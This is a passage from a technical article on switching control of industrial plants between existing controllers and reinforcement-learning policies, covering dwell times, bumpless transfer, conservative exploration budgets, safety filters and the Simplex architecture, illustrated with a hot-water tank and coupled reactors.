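$$Q(s_t, a_{\text{learned}}) \ge Q^{\dagger} + \nu \qquad \text{or} \qquad U_t \le p\,\lambda^{k}$$

Here $Q^{\dagger}$ is the highest value the critic has assigned to the learner's proposals so far in the episode, $\nu$ is a small margin, $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew at each step, and $k$ is the number of steps since the episode began. The learner gets control when the critic's estimate exceeds $Q^{\dagger}$ by at least $\nu$. Otherwise, it gets control with a probability that falls during the episode.

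In one test with a simulated underwater vehicle, each episode lasted 1,500 steps, and training began with $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.995$. Under the random condition, the learner had control 80% of the time at the beginning of an episode and 6.5% after 500 steps, or about 160 steps in all. The old controller therefore handles most of the end of the episode, whereas in jump-start RL the learner finishes it. This requires an old controller that can recover from any state the learner leaves behind. F. L. Smidth's kiln controllers would not meet this requirement, because they left restarts to the operators.

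The rule does not evaluate the action the old controller would take. It treats a rising estimate as a sign that the learner is doing well, which makes sense for a vehicle approaching its goal. On the tank, however, the estimate also rises as the expensive evening hours pass, regardless of how the burner is operated, so the learner could gain control at 11 p.m. simply because midnight was approaching.

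After each episode, the algorithm raises $p$ and $\lambda$ until both reach 1 and the learner makes every decision. In the experiments, this took 2.7 million of the 3 million steps, equivalent to 51 years on the tank. The algorithm follows a schedule fixed in advance and does not check whether the learner is ready. When the team removed the old controller earlier, the vehicle reached its goal less often.

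### Reaching the goal without the old controller

While the old controller is available, the learner can interrupt it only a limited number of times, because each new record must exceed the last by at least $\nu$ and the critic's estimates have an upper limit. If the estimates range over 10 units and $\nu$ is 0.01, the learner can set about 1,000 records. The random condition adds $p/(1-\lambda)$ steps on average, which is 160 for the vehicle. After that, only the old controller acts, so the plant reaches its goal whenever the old controller would bring it there. The proof assumes an episode that never ends, and Bolychev and colleagues offer it as an explanation of their results rather than a guarantee.

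A second theorem covers the learner alone. Suppose the two controllers together bring the plant within a distance $d^*$ of its goal and keep it there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be the expected value of the largest gap between the plant's path under both controllers and its path under the learner alone. For any extra distance $\delta$, the learner alone then satisfies

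$$P\big(\text{settles within } d^* + \delta\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose the combination keeps the tank within 1 °C of its target with probability 0.99, and the largest gap between the two paths averages 0.2 °C. Then the learner alone keeps the tank within 3 °C of the target with probability at least 0.99 − 0.2/2 = 0.89. If the gap averages 2 °C, the bound is below zero, so it gives no guarantee.

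An owner would struggle to use this bound before handover, because measuring $\Delta$ means running the learner alone many times. The paper also measures the gap between independent runs. The tank's temperature can differ by several degrees between two days under the same controller because the household uses different amounts of hot water, so $\Delta$ would be large even if the two policies were identical. The theorem also holds if both runs face the same disturbances, which an engineer can arrange only in a simulator.

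The experiments covered two simulated tasks. In the first, the underwater vehicle had to reach the surface without passing through a contaminated zone, which the old controller did not account for. In the second, a robot had to collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal, whereas the old controller drove straight to the goal. The team ran every learning method ten times with each of two standard RL algorithms, TD3 and SAC. The figures for the agency-transfer method come from the last 300,000 steps, when the old controller was no longer in use.

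| Measure | Agency transfer | Residual policy | RL from scratch | Old controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle reached goal, TD3 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 76.4% | 100% |
| Vehicle reached goal, SAC | 99.5% | 99.1% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Depth into contaminated zone, TD3 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Robot reached goal, TD3 | 94.1% | 76.2% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Robot reached goal, SAC | 85.1% | 66.6% | 11.0% | 100% |
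| Robot collected treasure, TD3 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 17.3% |

The agency-transfer method reached the goal most often of the three learning methods, although its lead over the residual policy with SAC on the vehicle task is too small to matter. It also did much better than the old controller on the part of each task that the old controller ignored. But the old controller never missed the goal, while the robot's learned policy missed it in 6% of episodes with TD3 and 15% with SAC. With failure rates that high, a plant owner would probably prefer the old controller.

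Bolychev and colleagues chose both tasks because each had a clear goal and an old controller that always reached it, which suited the method. They also state that the method does not impose safety constraints or guarantee that the learner will respect them. Entering the contaminated zone only reduced the reward, and the final policy still entered it slightly. None of the three switching methods has a published result on a working plant. Their scores come from different tasks, so ranking them would require a common test protocol.

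### How switching can destabilise a plant

All three methods assume that switching between controllers is safe if each one is safe by itself. This is true when a single number describes the plant's state. For example, if one controller multiplies a temperature error by 0.8 each minute and the other by 0.6, the error shrinks no matter how they alternate. But when the state includes two quantities that affect each other, switching can be unsafe even if each controller is safe by itself.

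Suppose two connected reactors have temperature errors $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each minute the errors change according to $x_{t+1} = A x_t$. The existing controller gives $A_1$ and the learner gives $A_2$:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The existing controller and the learner both halve each reactor's own temperature error every minute. But the existing controller also adds twice reactor 2's error to reactor 1's, and the learner adds twice reactor 1's error to reactor 2's. Each controller is stable when used alone. For example, if both reactors start 1 degree too hot under the existing controller, reactor 1 rises to 2.5 degrees too hot, then cools steadily and is less than 0.7 degrees too hot five minutes after the start.

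The result is very different if the two controllers take turns, one minute each:

| Minute | Controller | Error in reactor 1 (°C) | Error in reactor 2 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Existing | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Learner | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | Existing | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| 4 | Learner | 5.6 | 23.6 |

The existing controller moves heat error into reactor 1, and the learner then takes over at the worst moment and doubles it into reactor 2. The product of the two matrices shows the long-run growth:

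$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its larger eigenvalue is about 4.49, so the errors grow by a factor of roughly 4.5 every two minutes. Choosing the controller by coin toss each minute would still make the errors grow by 50% a minute on average.

A good critic would not choose this sequence. At minute 1, it would predict errors of 2.3 and 0.3 degrees from staying with the existing controller, and 1.3 and 5.3 degrees from switching. An untrained critic can't predict this reliably, and even a trained one may rate two actions almost equally, so that a little sensor noise switches control back and forth. The agency-transfer method switches back and forth by design, and at the start of a vehicle episode its random condition alone changes the controller about once every three steps.

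Control theorists studied switching between controllers long before anyone used it with learned policies. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) treats stability under arbitrary and restricted switching as separate problems. Arbitrary switching is safe if both controllers reduce the same measure of error at every step, because then no sequence of switches can make that error grow. The two reactors have no such measure, so they need a restriction on when control may switch.

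### Minimum dwell times

The usual restriction is a minimum dwell time, a period for which each controller must keep control before the other can take over. It gives the temporary rise after each switch time to die out. For the two reactors, the effect of different dwell times is easy to calculate:

| Minutes each controller keeps control | Error after one turn each, as a multiple of the starting error |
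|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.14 |

Turns of four minutes are slightly too short for the plant to settle, but five minutes is enough. Any turn of five minutes or more shrinks the combined error $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ by at least 37%, so the plant settles under any sequence of such turns, even if their lengths vary. The error can still more than double for a minute or two after a switch, and an operator may object even though the plant is mathematically stable.

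Under a strict dwell time, if the learner starts to overheat a reactor one minute into its turn, the old controller has to wait another four minutes to take over. A one-sided rule avoids this delay by letting the old controller take over at any moment, but requiring it to then keep control for a minimum time. With a minimum of six minutes in the reactor example, the combined error shrinks by at least 20% from one cycle to the next, however short or long the learner's turns are.

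Engineers rarely know both matrices for a real plant. A learner that trains every day also changes its behaviour, so a dwell time that was long enough on Monday may be too short on Friday. Engineers can instead wait until the plant has visibly settled, which takes at least three or four hours on a cement kiln. A gap between the thresholds for taking and returning control, like the tank's, also prevents noise from flipping the decision, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches.

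Jump-start RL cannot switch rapidly, because it changes controller once per episode. Shadow mode makes a new choice at every step and sets no minimum time between switches. The agency-transfer method limits how often the learner can interrupt the old controller, but not how close together the interruptions can be. A further theorem in the paper by Bolychev and colleagues limits how far the plant can stray during training. It requires the old controller to bring the plant toward the goal at a known rate. It also requires an extra rule that blocks the learner's random turns when the critic's estimate falls below its value at the start of the episode. The team used that rule only in the proof, not in the experiments.

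### Bumpless transfer

Even a single switch can disturb the plant if the incoming controller's first command is far from the outgoing controller's last one. Bumpless transfer means preparing the incoming controller so that the command doesn't jump. PID loops need it because their integral term keeps changing while another controller runs the plant.

Suppose a PID loop normally holds the tank at its setpoint of 70 °C with 20% burner power. Its proportional term adds 10 percentage points of power for each degree of error, and its integral term changes by 0.2 points a minute for each degree. At 5 p.m., a learner takes over and holds the water at 66 °C to save expensive energy. The PID program keeps calculating in the background but no longer controls the burner, so the 4-degree error persists and the integral term grows from 20% to 212% by 9 p.m.

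If control now returns from the learner to the loop, the loop's output is 252% and the burner runs at full power. The integral term can shrink only while the water is too hot, so the burner keeps firing long after the water has passed 70 °C. With the tank's 14 kW burner, the temperature peaks at about 80 °C, five degrees below the hard limit. The loop's tuning is not at fault, since it would have worked well if the loop had been in control all along.

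The remedy is to reset the integral term $I$ at the moment of handover so that the loop's first command equals the learner's last one:

$$I = u_{\text{learned}} - K e$$

Here $u_{\text{learned}}$ is the learner's last burner setting, $K$ the proportional constant and $e$ the current error. The derivative term is zero because the temperature is steady. For the tank, the formula gives 20 − 10 × 4 = −20%. The loop starts at 20% power, brings the water back to 70 °C in about two hours and overshoots by less than a degree. A household that wants hot water sooner may prefer a small jump in power at the switch.

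Some PID programs calculate the change in the command instead of the command itself. Leaving out the derivative term, this incremental form is

$$u_k = u_{k-1} + K_p(e_k - e_{k-1}) + K_i e_k \Delta t$$

If $u_{k-1}$ is the command that the plant actually received, the loop automatically continues from wherever the learner stopped.

The PID controller on EXL-50U, a fusion experiment run by the Chinese company ENN, holds a ring of hot plasma at the right height. Without control, any vertical displacement grows exponentially. In one series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in a disruption, and vertical movement caused 77% of those. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a simulator and then let it take over in more than ten real discharges. The policy kept the plasma stable for as long as it was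 in control. In seven discharges that the team selected as representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the PID controller's, and it used the control coil less.

These results show that a learned policy can take over a fast, unstable process on real hardware. However, each discharge is short and the next starts afresh, so the experiment has resets that a cement kiln lacks. Xing and colleagues also found in simulation that adding an integral term to the policy made it more robust to model errors. At handover, this term needs the same care as a PID loop's integral term, and so does any learned policy that uses its own past actions as inputs. While the old controller is running the plant, the program has to feed the policy the commands the plant actually received.

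When the learner takes over, its first command can also jump. If the old loop runs the burner at 20% and the learner's first command is 80%, an engineer can limit the change to 5 points a minute, which spreads it over 12 minutes. Meanwhile, the plant receives commands that neither controller issued, so the ramp has the same risks as blending. Among the learning methods, the pioneer policy of Zhang's team comes closest to bumpless transfer, because it reproduces the previous command when the weights change. None of the three switching algorithms includes a comparable step, although jump-start RL causes at most one jump per episode.

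A learner that only chooses setpoints avoids the integral problem because the PID loop underneath stays in control throughout. A sudden setpoint change still disturbs the plant. With the constants above, raising the setpoint by 5 degrees immediately adds 50 points of burner power, so the learner should change it gradually.

On-off equipment has no intermediate settings to pass through, so the program can wait to hand over until both controllers would choose the same setting. For the tank with the on-off burner, the handover could happen at any moment when both would leave the burner off. On most nights, the wait would be only minutes.

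## Limiting how much performance learning may cost

The switching methods decide which controller acts at each step, but none of them keeps track of what the learner's turns have cost in total. An owner who would refuse six months of poor control might still accept earning 5% less than usual, as long as the loss never exceeds 5% on any date. Conservative exploration means learning under such a limit. At every time $t$, the rewards earned so far must satisfy

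$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_s^{\text{existing}}$$

where $r_s^{\text{existing}}$ is what the existing controller would have earned at step $s$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the owner is willing to lose. If the plant measures costs instead of earnings, total cost must stay below $1+\alpha$ times the existing controller's cost. Safe policy improvement from fixed records also compares a new policy with the existing controller, but this condition applies to the whole period of learning on the plant.

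### Saving up for a trial

Suppose the existing controller earns 100 a day, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and the learner may earn as little as 60 a day. Before each trial, the program checks whether the condition would still hold if the learner earned only 60.

| Ordinary days so far | Total after a trial that earns 60 | Required total | May the trial run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 | No |
| 3 | 360 | 380 | No |
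| 6 | 660 | 665 | No |
| 7 | 760 | 760 | Yes |

Each ordinary day earns 5 more than the condition requires, which adds 5 to the budget for trials. A trial can use up to 35, so the learner must wait seven ordinary days before the first one. If the trial earns only 60, the budget falls to zero and the learner waits another seven days. If it earns 90, 30 remains and the learner can try again after one more ordinary day.

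The wait depends heavily on $\alpha$. At 10%, the first trial can take place after three ordinary days, and at 1% only after 39.

### Conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced this condition for bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and receives a noisy reward each time. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

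1. For each option, it computes a range that very probably contains the option's true average reward. The range narrows as the option collects more trials.
2. It proposes the option with the highest upper end, because that one could turn out to be the best.
3. It computes a pessimistic total. Days under the existing controller count at their known average, while past trials and the proposed one count at the lower end of their ranges.
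4. If this total satisfies the condition, the proposed option runs. Otherwise, the existing controller does.

In the plant example, suppose the learner wants to test one new setting, and daily earnings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10. With 95% confidence, the simpler of the paper's two formulas puts the lower end of the range after $T$ trials at

$$\text{average so far} - 10\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(20\,T^3)}{T}}$$

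If every trial earns 110, the lower end is already 85.5 after the first trial. The budget from the first seven days is then enough for every further trial, so the new setting can run every day from day 8. After nine trials, the lower end passes 95 and the setting can run without the budget.

If every trial earns 90, the program needs 26 trials to conclude that the setting is worse than the existing controller. It also needs 79 ordinary days to offset their possible losses, because its calculation allows for each trial having been worse than it looked. The whole test takes 105 days and costs 260, or 2.5% of normal earnings. A good setting is accepted quickly. Rejecting a mediocre one takes months, but the loss stays well below the 5% limit.

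Wu and colleagues compared Conservative UCB with a simpler plan that runs the existing controller until it has built up enough allowance to cover the largest possible loss from learning. If that loss were 1,000, the existing controller would have to run for 200 days before the first trial. Conservative UCB builds up the allowance over time, so the limit on losses adds a separate term to the loss from learning instead of multiplying it. That term is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so halving the permitted loss doubles the term. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid an added loss of roughly this size in the worst case.

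In simulations with five options, the algorithm eventually did almost as well as an unrestricted one. It performed only slightly worse when it also had to learn the existing option's average reward. The main version assumes average rewards never change, which is doubtful for a plant whose heat exchangers are getting dirtier. Another version in the same paper lets the rewards of the new options change arbitrarily, but the extra reward it loses grows with $1/\alpha^2$, and it still assumes the existing option earns a fixed reward.

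### Weather, prices and other conditions

A cooling plant performs differently on hot and mild days, so one average per setting isn't enough. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as outdoor temperature and load, with unknown weights. The algorithm keeps a set of weights that fit the data and allows a new action only if the limit on lost performance holds for the worst weights in the set.

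The number of rounds spent on the existing controller has a proven upper limit that does not grow with time. With two features, modest noise, an existing controller that earns half the maximum reward and $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is more than 300,000 rounds, or over five years of ten-minute decisions. The algorithm would probably need far fewer in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

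Kazerouni and colleagues also note that data from the existing controller may reveal the weights only in a limited range of conditions, just as the tank's records contain nothing about water at 80 °C.

Plant costs are rarely a weighted sum of features. Pump power, for example, rises much faster than flow. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear costs and reports that its guarantee held on real-world data.

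### When a bad trial spoils the next day

In a bandit problem, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. On the tank, a learner that leaves the water cold at midnight also lowers the next day's earnings, because the existing controller has to reheat the water. Suppose a trial day earns 60 and the next day, under the existing controller, earns 85 instead of 100. After seven ordinary days, the trial and the day after it, the total is 845, but the condition requires 855. The learner should have waited nine ordinary days before the trial.

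Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse this problem for RL. They point out that returning to the existing controller may not rebuild the budget immediately, because the learner may have left the plant in a state from which even that controller performs badly.

Garcelon's team compares expected rewards, given the sequence of policies that the program actually used. A guarantee on the rewards actually received is impossible in general, because chance can lower the rewards of even the best policy. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does constrain the rewards actually received, but it assumes that the existing option always yields the same known reward. A plant that satisfies the condition on expected rewards can still receive less than 95% of the old controller's total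 in an unlucky month.

The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It finds the policy that would perform best under the most favourable model, then evaluates that policy under the least favourable one. If the condition still holds, the policy runs for a whole episode. Otherwise, the existing controller runs, and the algorithm learns from the data it generates.

In a simulated warehouse with space for six items, the existing policy earned an average of 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best possible policy. CUCRL2 never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, while the same algorithm without the check broke it often, especially when $\alpha$ was small. The full test lasted 70,000 steps, or more than 5,800 years of monthly orders.

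The guarantee also requires that every possible policy eventually reaches every state. The tank doesn't meet this requirement, because the water never returns to 75 °C under a policy that never lights the burner. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether the requirement is necessary. They found that the problem is easier when episodes have a fixed length and start from the same state, but a running plant can't be reset this way.

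### Stricter limits on each trial

A limit on the running total allows a very bad day after enough ordinary ones. Some later methods forbid this. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to stay close to the existing controller's. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study limits that apply in every round, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least $1-\alpha$ times that of the existing action. Under this last rule, the learner in the plant example could never try a setting that might average 60, however many ordinary days came first. It would have to begin with small changes whose effects it could predict.

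Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, limit the running total at every step of every episode, with certainty instead of high probability. They separate the reward, which the learner tries to increase, from a cost that must stay under control. If $J_h$ is the total cost after $h$ steps and $J_h^{\dagger}$ is what the existing controller would have incurred under the same conditions, then

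$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + h\,b$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, the learner may cost 10% more than the existing controller, plus 0.1 per step.

Nobody can observe $J_h^{\dagger}$ once the learner has acted, so the method bounds it under several assumptions. The cost and the plant's next state must change gradually with the current state and action, and engineers must know the maximum rates of change. They must also know the minimum cost per step, $\epsilon$, which may be zero. The existing controller's action must change gradually with the state, and engineers must know a limit on how far apart two runs under that controller can get when they start from slightly different states.

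From these values, the program calculates how far the next action may depart from the existing controller's:

$$\Gamma_h\,\lVert a_h - a_h^{\text{existing}}\rVert \le D_h$$

The remaining allowance, $D_h$, starts at $\lambda\epsilon + b$, grows by at least this amount at each step, and shrinks when the learner departs from the existing controller. The factor $\Gamma_h$ measures how much a departure now could add to all later costs. If the learner proposes an action outside the permitted range, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

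Suppose the tank has an adjustable burner that is set once an hour, and the cost is at least 1 per hour. A change of 1 kW or 1 °C changes the cost by at most 1, and 1 kW heats the water by at most 1 °C in an hour. The existing controller adjusts the burner by at most 1 kW per degree and halves any temperature difference every hour. $\Gamma$ is about 5 and the initial allowance is 0.2, so the learner's first action may differ from the existing controller's by 0.04 kW. If the learner copies the existing controller for eleven hours and costs stay at their minimum, its next action may differ by 0.48 kW. An on-off 14 kW burner could not make such small changes. If temperature differences never shrank, the first permitted change in a 24-hour episode would be about 0.004 kW.

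Certainty therefore requires keeping the changes small. Yang and colleagues show that this can prevent the learned policy from ever reaching the highest possible reward, however long it trains, because the best policy may be too far from the existing controller.

### A simulated data centre

Yang's team tested the method on a simulated data centre where the controller sets how much computing to run each hour. The reward combined carbon efficiency and revenue, with a penalty for sudden changes, and the cost rose with the amount of unfinished work. The simulation used 2019 records of California's hourly renewable generation and of demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The existing controller was designed only to finish work quickly. The learners trained for 4,000 episodes, and the team tested them on data from November and December.

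The existing controller had an average cost of 27.9 and a worst-case cost of 35.0. RL without a cost limit averaged 2,070 and reached 5,016 in the worst case. Constrained RL, which limited only the average cost, met that limit but still broke the anytime limit in 27.5% of cases at $\lambda = 2$ and 58.6% at $\lambda = 6$. A larger $\lambda$ loosened the anytime limit but also relaxed the average limit during training, which may explain the higher rate at $\lambda = 6$.

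The anytime method never broke its limit, even with an untrained network with random parameters, so the check doesn't depend on the quality of the learned policy. The random network did earn very little reward, however. Training with the check in place earned more reward than adding the check after training, because the policy could learn how to use its allowance.

However, the limits in these comparisons were loose. At $\lambda = 2$, the learner could incur three times the existing controller's cost, plus at least 2 per step. A plant owner would probably want a value closer to $\lambda = 0.05$, which would leave the learner much less room to improve.

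### Newer methods and deterministic controllers

A 5% limit on performance loss lets the learner lose 5% indefinitely. On a plant that earns 100 a day, the permitted loss reaches 5,000 after 1,000 days. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) instead bounds the expected total loss by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. Apart from constants, this bound doubles between the thousandth and the millionth decision.

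The DUET algorithm suits problems in which each decision selects several components, such as which chillers to run, and each selected component's cost is measured. At each step, DUET randomly picks the existing controller or the learner, at first with equal probability. If the learner's estimated excess cost exceeds a budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a lower probability of being picked. If the existing controller appears to perform much worse than the best fixed choice, DUET doubles the learner's probability.

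DUET needs an existing controller that has some chance of selecting every component. A fixed rule that never runs chiller 3 doesn't qualify, for much the same reason that SPIBB could not improve on the tank's on-off rule. Hu and colleagues prove that without this property, keeping losses relative to the existing controller this low can make the total shortfall from the best choice grow almost in proportion to time. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks very slowly at best. The guarantee covers only the expected loss, and the model leaves out effects such as water left cold for the next day.

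*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable risk of breaking a constraint. The method uses data from a safe policy, here the existing controller, to calculate the largest factor $\beta$ by which the new policy may increase the probability of any action. If the existing controller chooses full burner power 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 3, the new policy may choose it at most 30% of the time. The new policy can't choose an action that the existing controller never takes. The paper's experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, where moderate risk limits sometimes improved results by avoiding useless trials.

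### Applying the condition to a plant

On trial days, the program can only estimate what the existing controller would have earned. Suppose it estimates 100 for the one trial day in eight, but the day is mild and the existing controller would have earned 130. The required total is then 788.5, so a trial that earns 60 breaks the condition, even though it would meet the condition if the estimate were correct. An owner can reduce this error by comparing days with similar weather and demand, but needs a larger reserve to cover the remaining error.

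The worst case is harder to estimate, and it determines how long the plant must wait before the first trial. If a bad trial could stop production and lose 5,000, the plant would need 1,019 ordinary days first, or almost three years. If the owner assumes a worst case of 60 and the plant then loses 5,000, the guarantee fails. A fallback that ends a bad trial early makes the method much more practical. If the fallback ensures that a trial day earns at least 90, one ordinary day is enough.

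A limit on total performance also doesn't protect the equipment. If the tank overheats once from 85 to 86 °C, the extra heat costs about 12 cents at the cheap rate, which barely changes the monthly bill. Even the anytime limit applies to accumulated cost, so earlier savings can offset one bad hour. Every action therefore needs a separate check against the temperature limit.

None of these papers reports running its method on an industrial plant. Their evidence is proofs, simulations and tests on data from other fields. But an owner can use a spreadsheet to apply the basic condition to an ordinary trial. The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the existing rules and the learner. If the existing rules earn 100 a day and the owner accepts a 5% loss, the learner's days must average at least 90 for that schedule to meet the condition. If they might average less, the owner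 should begin with fewer learner days.

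## Blocking unsafe actions and returning control to the old controller

A limit on lost performance can't protect the hot-water tank from overheating, so the plant also needs a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes or rejects it if it could break a constraint. The simplest filters need only a list of forbidden commands, while the most demanding ones predict the plant's behavior over the next minutes or hours.

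### Action limits and masks

A fixed limit confines a command to a set range. If the learner may choose setpoints between 60 and 80 °C and proposes 90, the program sends 80. This works even if the learner's output is nonsense, but it restricts only the command, not the plant's response. On the tank, for example, switching the burner on is harmless at 70 °C but dangerous at 84 °C. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, note that bounding the actions is easy in a power grid, but keeping the grid's next state within its limits is hard.

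An action mask removes the actions that are forbidden in the current state before the policy chooses. The tank's 14 kW burner heats the water by about 2 °C between decisions, so a mask would remove "on" whenever the water is above 83 °C. The Darmstadt policy used a mask to enforce minimum running times. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists similar pruning of actions among the safety measures in recent work on building and plant control.

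Masks are easiest to apply when the policy chooses from a short list of actions, but they can rule out every action on the list. Suppose the burner must run for at least 20 minutes once lit, and the water passes its 83 °C limit after ten. The temperature limit then forbids "on", and the minimum running time forbids "off". Engineers have to decide in advance which rule to override, and here it should be the minimum running time.

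### Shields

A shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the check as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 only if the program can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$:

$$a_{\text{plant}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{learned}} & \text{if } \varphi(s, a_{\text{learned}}) = 1 \\ a_{\text{replacement}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

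The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. To count as safe, an action must also leave at least one safe action available afterwards. The replacement for a rejected action can be a random verified action or a trusted controller's command. A plant owner would normally choose the existing controller, since random commands wear out equipment and confuse operators.

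Krasowski's team compared replacement with masking and with projection, which picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. They trained five RL algorithms to balance a simulated pendulum and stabilise a simulated quadrotor. All three approaches prevented every violation, and replacement performed best on average, although it is comparatively simple to build. Both tasks have well-known physics, so the experiments show how the approaches affect learning when the safety check is correct, but not how hard it is to build a correct check for a cement kiln.

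### Predictive safety filters

Suppose the tank has an adjustable 14 kW burner, the water is at 84 °C, and the learner proposes full power. Ignoring heat losses, this would heat the water to 86 °C in ten minutes, above the 85 °C limit. A shield would hand the decision to the old rule, which turns the burner off. A predictive safety filter would instead make the smallest change to the proposal that keeps the plant safe. It would lower the burner to 7 kW, which would bring the water to 85 °C in ten minutes.

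Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a filter of this kind that works with any RL algorithm. At each step, it plans $N$ actions ahead by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - a_{\text{learned}} \rVert$$

subject to

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \qquad x_i \in X, \qquad u_i \in U, \qquad x_N \in S$$

Here $x_0$ is the plant's current state and $f$ is a model that predicts the next state. Every planned state must stay within the plant's limits $X$, and every action within the equipment's limits $U$. The plan must end in $S$, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Only the first action, $u_0$, goes to the plant. If a safe plan can start with the learner's proposed action, the filter leaves that action unchanged.

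The plan has to cover several steps because some effects are delayed. If hot metal around the burner warmed the water by another 0.5 °C after the burner stopped, 7 kW would break the limit one step later, so the filter would allow only about 3.5 kW.

The filter also stores the plan behind each action it accepts. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the stored one, and when that plan ends, the known controller for $S$ takes over. The stored plan depends on the model's predictions, which are less certain further ahead, so the full version of the method uses tighter limits for later steps. With a limit of 85 °C, if the predicted temperature could be wrong by 0.3 °C after one step and 0.6 °C after two, the plan must stay below 84.7 °C at the first step and 84.4 °C at the second. This keeps the plant within its limits with a chosen probability, provided the estimate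 of the model's error is right.

Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum. On a plant, it needs almost everything MPC needs, so an owner who can build the filter could consider controlling the plant with MPC directly. However, the filter's model only has to predict whether the plant will stay within its limits, not which of two safe actions will save more money.

### The Simplex architecture

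The Simplex architecture returns control to a trusted controller while that controller can still prevent a violation. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for process-control systems that was then about 20 years old. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system runs. Replacing an existing plant controller is much the same task.

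A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a trusted controller, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. In a plant, the high-performance controller would be the learner, the trusted one would be the existing controller, and the monitor would be a small separate program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that puts most of the verification effort into the trusted controller, the monitor and the switching logic, because current certification standards offer no way to verify the high-performance controller. The learner can then be retrained every night without a new safety proof.

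The monitor has to identify the recoverable states, those from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within its limits. Suppose the tank has a larger burner that can heat the water by 0.5 °C a minute. The old controller closes the fuel valve gradually and needs five minutes to reverse a rise. In the worst case, the water warms by 2.5 °C after the old controller takes over, so it must take over at 82.5 °C or below to keep the water within the 85 °C limit.

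The monitor can't wait for 82.5 °C, because it checks the temperature only every three minutes and the water can warm by 1.5 °C between checks. Control must therefore return at

$$T_{\text{switch}} = 85 - 0.5 \times (3 + 5) = 81\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

If a check finds the water just below 81 °C, the learner keeps control for three more minutes, and the water reaches almost 82.5 °C. The old controller then takes over, and the temperature peaks just below 85 °C. Checking every minute would allow a threshold of 82 °C. Even with the threshold at 81 °C, the learner can heat the water to 80 °C before the evening price rise, so the protection restricts it very little here.

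The old rules in Darmstadt took over only after the water had left its permitted range. That is acceptable when the range protects comfort or production, but not when leaving it damages equipment.

### Giving control back to the learner

In the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently after a takeover (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). This is the safest choice, but a learner that approached the limit once would never act again.

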